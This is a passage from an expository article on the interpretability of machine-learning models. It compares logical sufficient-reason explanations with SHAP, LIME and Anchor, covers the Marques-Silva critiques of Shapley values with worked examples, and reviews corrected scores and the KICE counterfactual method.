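Yu and colleagues' software removes the rules one at a time and checks whether the explanation still holds, which leaves a minimal list of rules that the explanation depends on. In the census example, this list would include the doubtful rule about separated men, so a user could see it and reject it.

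### How SHAP became more "correct"

The same study used logical explanations to grade other methods. For SHAP, Yu and colleagues took the features whose scores supported the prediction and checked whether those features guarantee it. They did the same for LIME and for Anchor, which uses sampling to search for an if-then rule that explains the prediction. The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed, without and with the mined rules.

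| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 49% → 92% | 73% → 94% | 59% → 95% |
| LIME | 6% → 31% | 38% → 61% | 8% → 48% |
| Anchor | 24% → 74% | 14% → 73% | 7% → 70% |

SHAP's scores were the same in both tests. The rules removed counterexamples, so more of the same feature sets passed. Yu and colleagues argue that the second test is more realistic, which is true to the extent that the removed inputs are impossible. Since the rules came from the data, some of the improvement may be due to false rules. Repeating the test with only the rules an expert has confirmed would separate the effect of true rules from that of false ones.

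Long lists of features are also more likely to pass the test, because the set of all features always guarantees the prediction. Most of the SHAP, LIME and Anchor explanations that passed were much larger than necessary. A 95% pass rate therefore doesn't show that SHAP identifies the features that matter most.

### Redundant reasons

Some poor explanations remain even when the search is limited to possible inputs. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) gives the example of a model that returns 1 if a person is female or pregnant, under the rule that only women can be pregnant. For a pregnant woman, {female} and {pregnant} are each a sufficient reason. But {pregnant} is redundant, because a decision that holds for all women also holds for pregnant women.

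The number of redundant reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features. In another of their examples, a model returns its last feature, which a rule requires to be 1 exactly when at least about half of the others are. With 21 features, the threshold is 10 of the other 20. If all features are 1, any 10 of those 20 guarantee the prediction, so there are 184,756 such sets, none of which include the feature the model uses.

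Cooper and Amgoud remove these sets by comparing coverage. The coverage of a set of feature values is the set of possible inputs that match it:

cov(E) = { x : x obeys the rules and matches E }

A reason E is discarded if another set E′ also guarantees the prediction and covers every input that E covers, plus others. For example, if {female} and {pregnant} both guarantee the prediction, {pregnant} is discarded because it covers only some women, while {female} covers all of them. In the model with 21 features, the last feature covers 616,666 possible inputs and each set of ten features covers only 1,024 of these, so only the last feature remains as a reason.

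The test selects the most general reason, which may not be the one the model uses. Suppose a model returns 1 for anyone with a dog or a cat, and the data also contain a "pet" column that is 1 for exactly these people. For a dog owner, the test keeps "has a pet" and discards "has a dog", even if the model never uses the pet column.

Another problem is that different reasons can cover the same inputs, as a reason about x1 and its equivalent about x2 do under the earlier rule x2 = 2·x1. Cooper and Amgoud's strictest definition keeps only one reason from each such group, and the model may use a different one.

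### The cost of checking coverage

Checking whether a set of features guarantees a prediction is co-NP-complete, so it is hard in the worst case. A counterexample is easy to verify, but showing that none exists can require searching exponentially many inputs. Modern solvers still often handle the problem well.

Comparing coverage adds a second search inside the first. For every rival set, the software must find an input showing that the rival either fails to guarantee the prediction or does not cover more. Cooper and Amgoud prove that this problem is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class researchers believe is harder still. With n features, finding one explanation takes at most n of these tests.

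Checking only the m rows of a dataset takes less computation. The time to find an ordinary sufficient reason then grows with m·n², where n is the number of features, and the time to find one that passes the coverage test grows with m²·n². For 10,000 rows and 20 features, these expressions equal 4 million and 40 billion.

Reasons checked only against a dataset take less computation to find, but they lose a property that Cooper and Amgoud call coherence. Suppose a model classifies a mouse as a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and an eagle as a non-mammal because it lays eggs. Both reasons can hold for every animal in a dataset that has no platypus. A platypus feeds its young milk and lays eggs, so the two reasons guarantee opposite predictions for it. Reasons that hold for all possible inputs can't conflict in this way.

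### The logical critique of Shapley values

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) use sufficient reasons to judge Shapley values. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant feature is also absent from every contrastive explanation, so it is never needed to guarantee or change the prediction. They argue that a feature should score zero if and only if it is irrelevant.

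Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, show with a very small model that Shapley values can do the reverse:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1), x1 = 1 guarantees an output of 1 whatever x2 is, so {x1} is the only sufficient reason and x2 is irrelevant. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 3/4 when neither feature is known, 1 when only x1 is known, 5/4 when only x2 is known, and 1 when both are known.

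Knowing x1 changes the average by 1/4 if it comes first and by −1/4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. Knowing x2 changes the average by 1/2 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1/4, which is the entire attribution even though x2 is irrelevant.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features on every possible instance. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one instance. This percentage overstates how often the problem occurs, because a function counts even if only one of its 16 instances is affected. The paper found 105,184 cases among about 1.05 million instances, so at most about 10% of instances are affected. An irrelevant feature has the highest score in 1,664 instances, or 0.16%. Trained models are not a random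 sample of these functions, so the rates in practice could be quite different.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that functions with these problems exist for arbitrarily large numbers of features. One of its functions works like an alarm that rings if it is switched on and exactly one of three doors is open. Suppose the alarm is on and all the doors are closed, so it is silent. The switch is irrelevant, because turning it off would not make the alarm ring, but it has the largest Shapley value, 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each closed door.

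### Replies to the critique

The alarm example also suggests a defence of Shapley values. Being switched on makes ringing more likely on average, and the positive score correctly reflects this. On this view, Shapley values measure how features change the average output, while sufficient reasons identify what guarantees a prediction, so there is no reason to expect the two to agree. The null-feature axiom does not require a score of zero for the switch either, because the switch changes the expected output for some coalitions.

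Marques-Silva and Huang reject the appeal to the sign, because the switch plays no part in keeping the alarm silent or making it ring. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) also prove that minimal adversarial examples (altered inputs that change a model's prediction) never change an irrelevant feature. This result makes relevance easier to grasp, but it is not independent evidence. A minimal set of features whose change alters the prediction is a contrastive explanation by definition, so the argument restates the criterion that defenders of Shapley values reject.

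A more serious weakness is that relevance depends on which inputs are possible. Suppose the earlier model that relies on a hospital's printed mark, x1 − x2 + 5m, diagnoses the disease whenever its output is positive. For the patient with x1 = 3, x2 = 2 and m = 1, the only sufficient reason without rules is {x1, x2}, because x1 − x2 = 1 keeps the output positive with or without the mark. The mark is therefore irrelevant, and by the critics' standard it should score zero.

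But for real patients, x1 − x2 is always 1 or −1. Under this rule, the mark alone guarantees the diagnosis, because the output is at least 4 whenever m = 1. The rule therefore makes the mark relevant, and its high score is a useful warning. A logical explanation that leaves out the rule would hide the flaw.

The critique is convincing against reading a high Shapley value as "this feature decided the outcome", but it doesn't show that Shapley values fail as a measure of average effects. NeurIPS did not accept *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* in 2023, and Huang and Marques-Silva recommend reading the public reviews. *Communications of the ACM* accepted an extensively revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*.

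### Corrected scores

The critics have since proposed new scores that keep the Shapley formula but change v(S), the value of a coalition S of features. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) compares several choices of v(S). *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the critique to models with numerical outputs and defines v(S) as the probability that the output stays similar when the features in S are fixed.

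In the example with two features, this probability is 1/2 with nothing known, 1 with x1 known, 1/2 with x2 known and 1 with both known. The scores are therefore 1/2 for x1 and 0 for x2, as the critics want. But in the alarm example, the irrelevant switch still ranks first. The probability that the alarm stays silent is 1 minus the probability that it rings, so every score changes sign but keeps its size.

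*The Explanation Game* (2025) adopts a stricter value based on sufficient reasons:

v(S) = 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise

A feature's score is now the share of orders in which it completes the guarantee. An irrelevant feature never does this, so it scores 0, while every relevant feature scores above 0. In the alarm example, each closed door scores 1/3 and the switch scores 0. This score resembles measures of voting power, which count how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

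The new scores have drawbacks too. They add up to 1 rather than to the change in the output, and they don't show whether a feature raises or lowers it. They also treat a coalition of features that preserves the prediction for 99.9% of inputs the same as one that preserves it for none.

The scores also depend on the rules. For the patient with the hospital mark, the scores for x1, x2 and m are 1/2, 1/2 and 0 without the rule about x1 − x2, and 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 with it. However, adding rules does not prevent redundant credit. In Cooper and Amgoud's model with 21 features, the one feature that the model uses would get 10/21, and the 20 features that it does not use would share the rest.

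Huang and Marques-Silva had already warned that a corrected score would be hard to compute. For one class of logical circuits, ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute exactly, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. Computing a score that is zero only for irrelevant features would also decide relevance, so no fast exact method can exist for these circuits unless P = NP.

### Familiar features in the search for a counterfactual

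A contrastive explanation names the features to change, and a counterfactual also gives their new values. *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations* (Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues, 2022) describes two earlier ways to add knowledge to the search for a counterfactual. Ustun and colleagues exclude changes that a person cannot make, such as becoming younger, and Mahajan and colleagues penalise changes that conflict with known causal relationships.

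Jeyasothy and colleagues use a different kind of knowledge, which is what features the user is familiar with. In their example, a patient at risk of diabetes could lower the predicted risk by reducing blood sugar by 0.5 g/L and eating 50 g more carbohydrate. A patient unfamiliar with these measures may prefer the explanation "run 30 minutes longer and lose 2 kg".

Their method, KICE, searches for an input e with a different prediction that minimises

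Σᵢ (xᵢ − eᵢ)² + λ · Σ_{i not in K} (xᵢ − eᵢ)²

where K contains the familiar features. The first term keeps the overall change small. The second is the knowledge term, which makes changes to unfamiliar features more costly. KICE draws random points in growing ellipses around x, narrower in the unfamiliar directions, until one of them gets a different prediction.

The knowledge term can serve two opposite aims. An explanation can agree with what users know by keeping to familiar features, or it can add to their knowledge by pointing to unfamiliar ones. For the second aim, one penalises changes to the familiar features instead. Suppose the decision changes once k + 2u reaches 5, where k is the change in a familiar feature and u the change in an unfamiliar one:

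| Aim | k | u | k² + u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change (λ = 0) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Agree with the user's knowledge (λ = 3) | 2.5 | 1.25 | 7.8 |
| Add to the user's knowledge (λ = 3) | 0.29 | 2.35 | 5.6 |
| Familiar features only | 5 | 0 | 25 |

All four changes alter the model's decision, so each explanation is true of the model, but they leave out different things. Jeyasothy and colleagues suggest that a bank customer may need familiar terms, and that the right aim depends on the user. KICE implements only the first aim.

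They tested KICE on three datasets, comparing it with a search for the smallest change and a search limited to familiar features. On the breast cancer data, the average squared change was 8.8 for the smallest change, 10.7 for KICE and 22.4 for familiar features only. Changes to unfamiliar features accounted for 7.3, 1.3 and 0 of these totals, respectively. These averages leave out the 11% of cases in which no change to familiar features alone altered the decision. KICE can still return an answer in those cases because it penalises changes to unfamiliar features without excluding them.

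The results show that the search finds the intended compromise. The study had no human participants, so it did not test whether people understand the explanations better. Jeyasothy and colleagues defined the "familiar" features as those that appeared in a small decision tree, and chose λ for each dataset to produce interesting results.

Using knowledge of which features are familiar is also riskier than using a rule about which inputs are possible. For the patient with the hospital mark, a search that strongly penalises changes to the mark would lower x1 from 3 to 0 and raise x2 from 2 to 5, bringing the output to the threshold of 0. The explanation mentions only medical measurements but describes a patient who cannot exist. If the search allows only possible combinations of x1 and x2, it has to change the mark as well, because every possible patient with the mark gets the same diagnosis.
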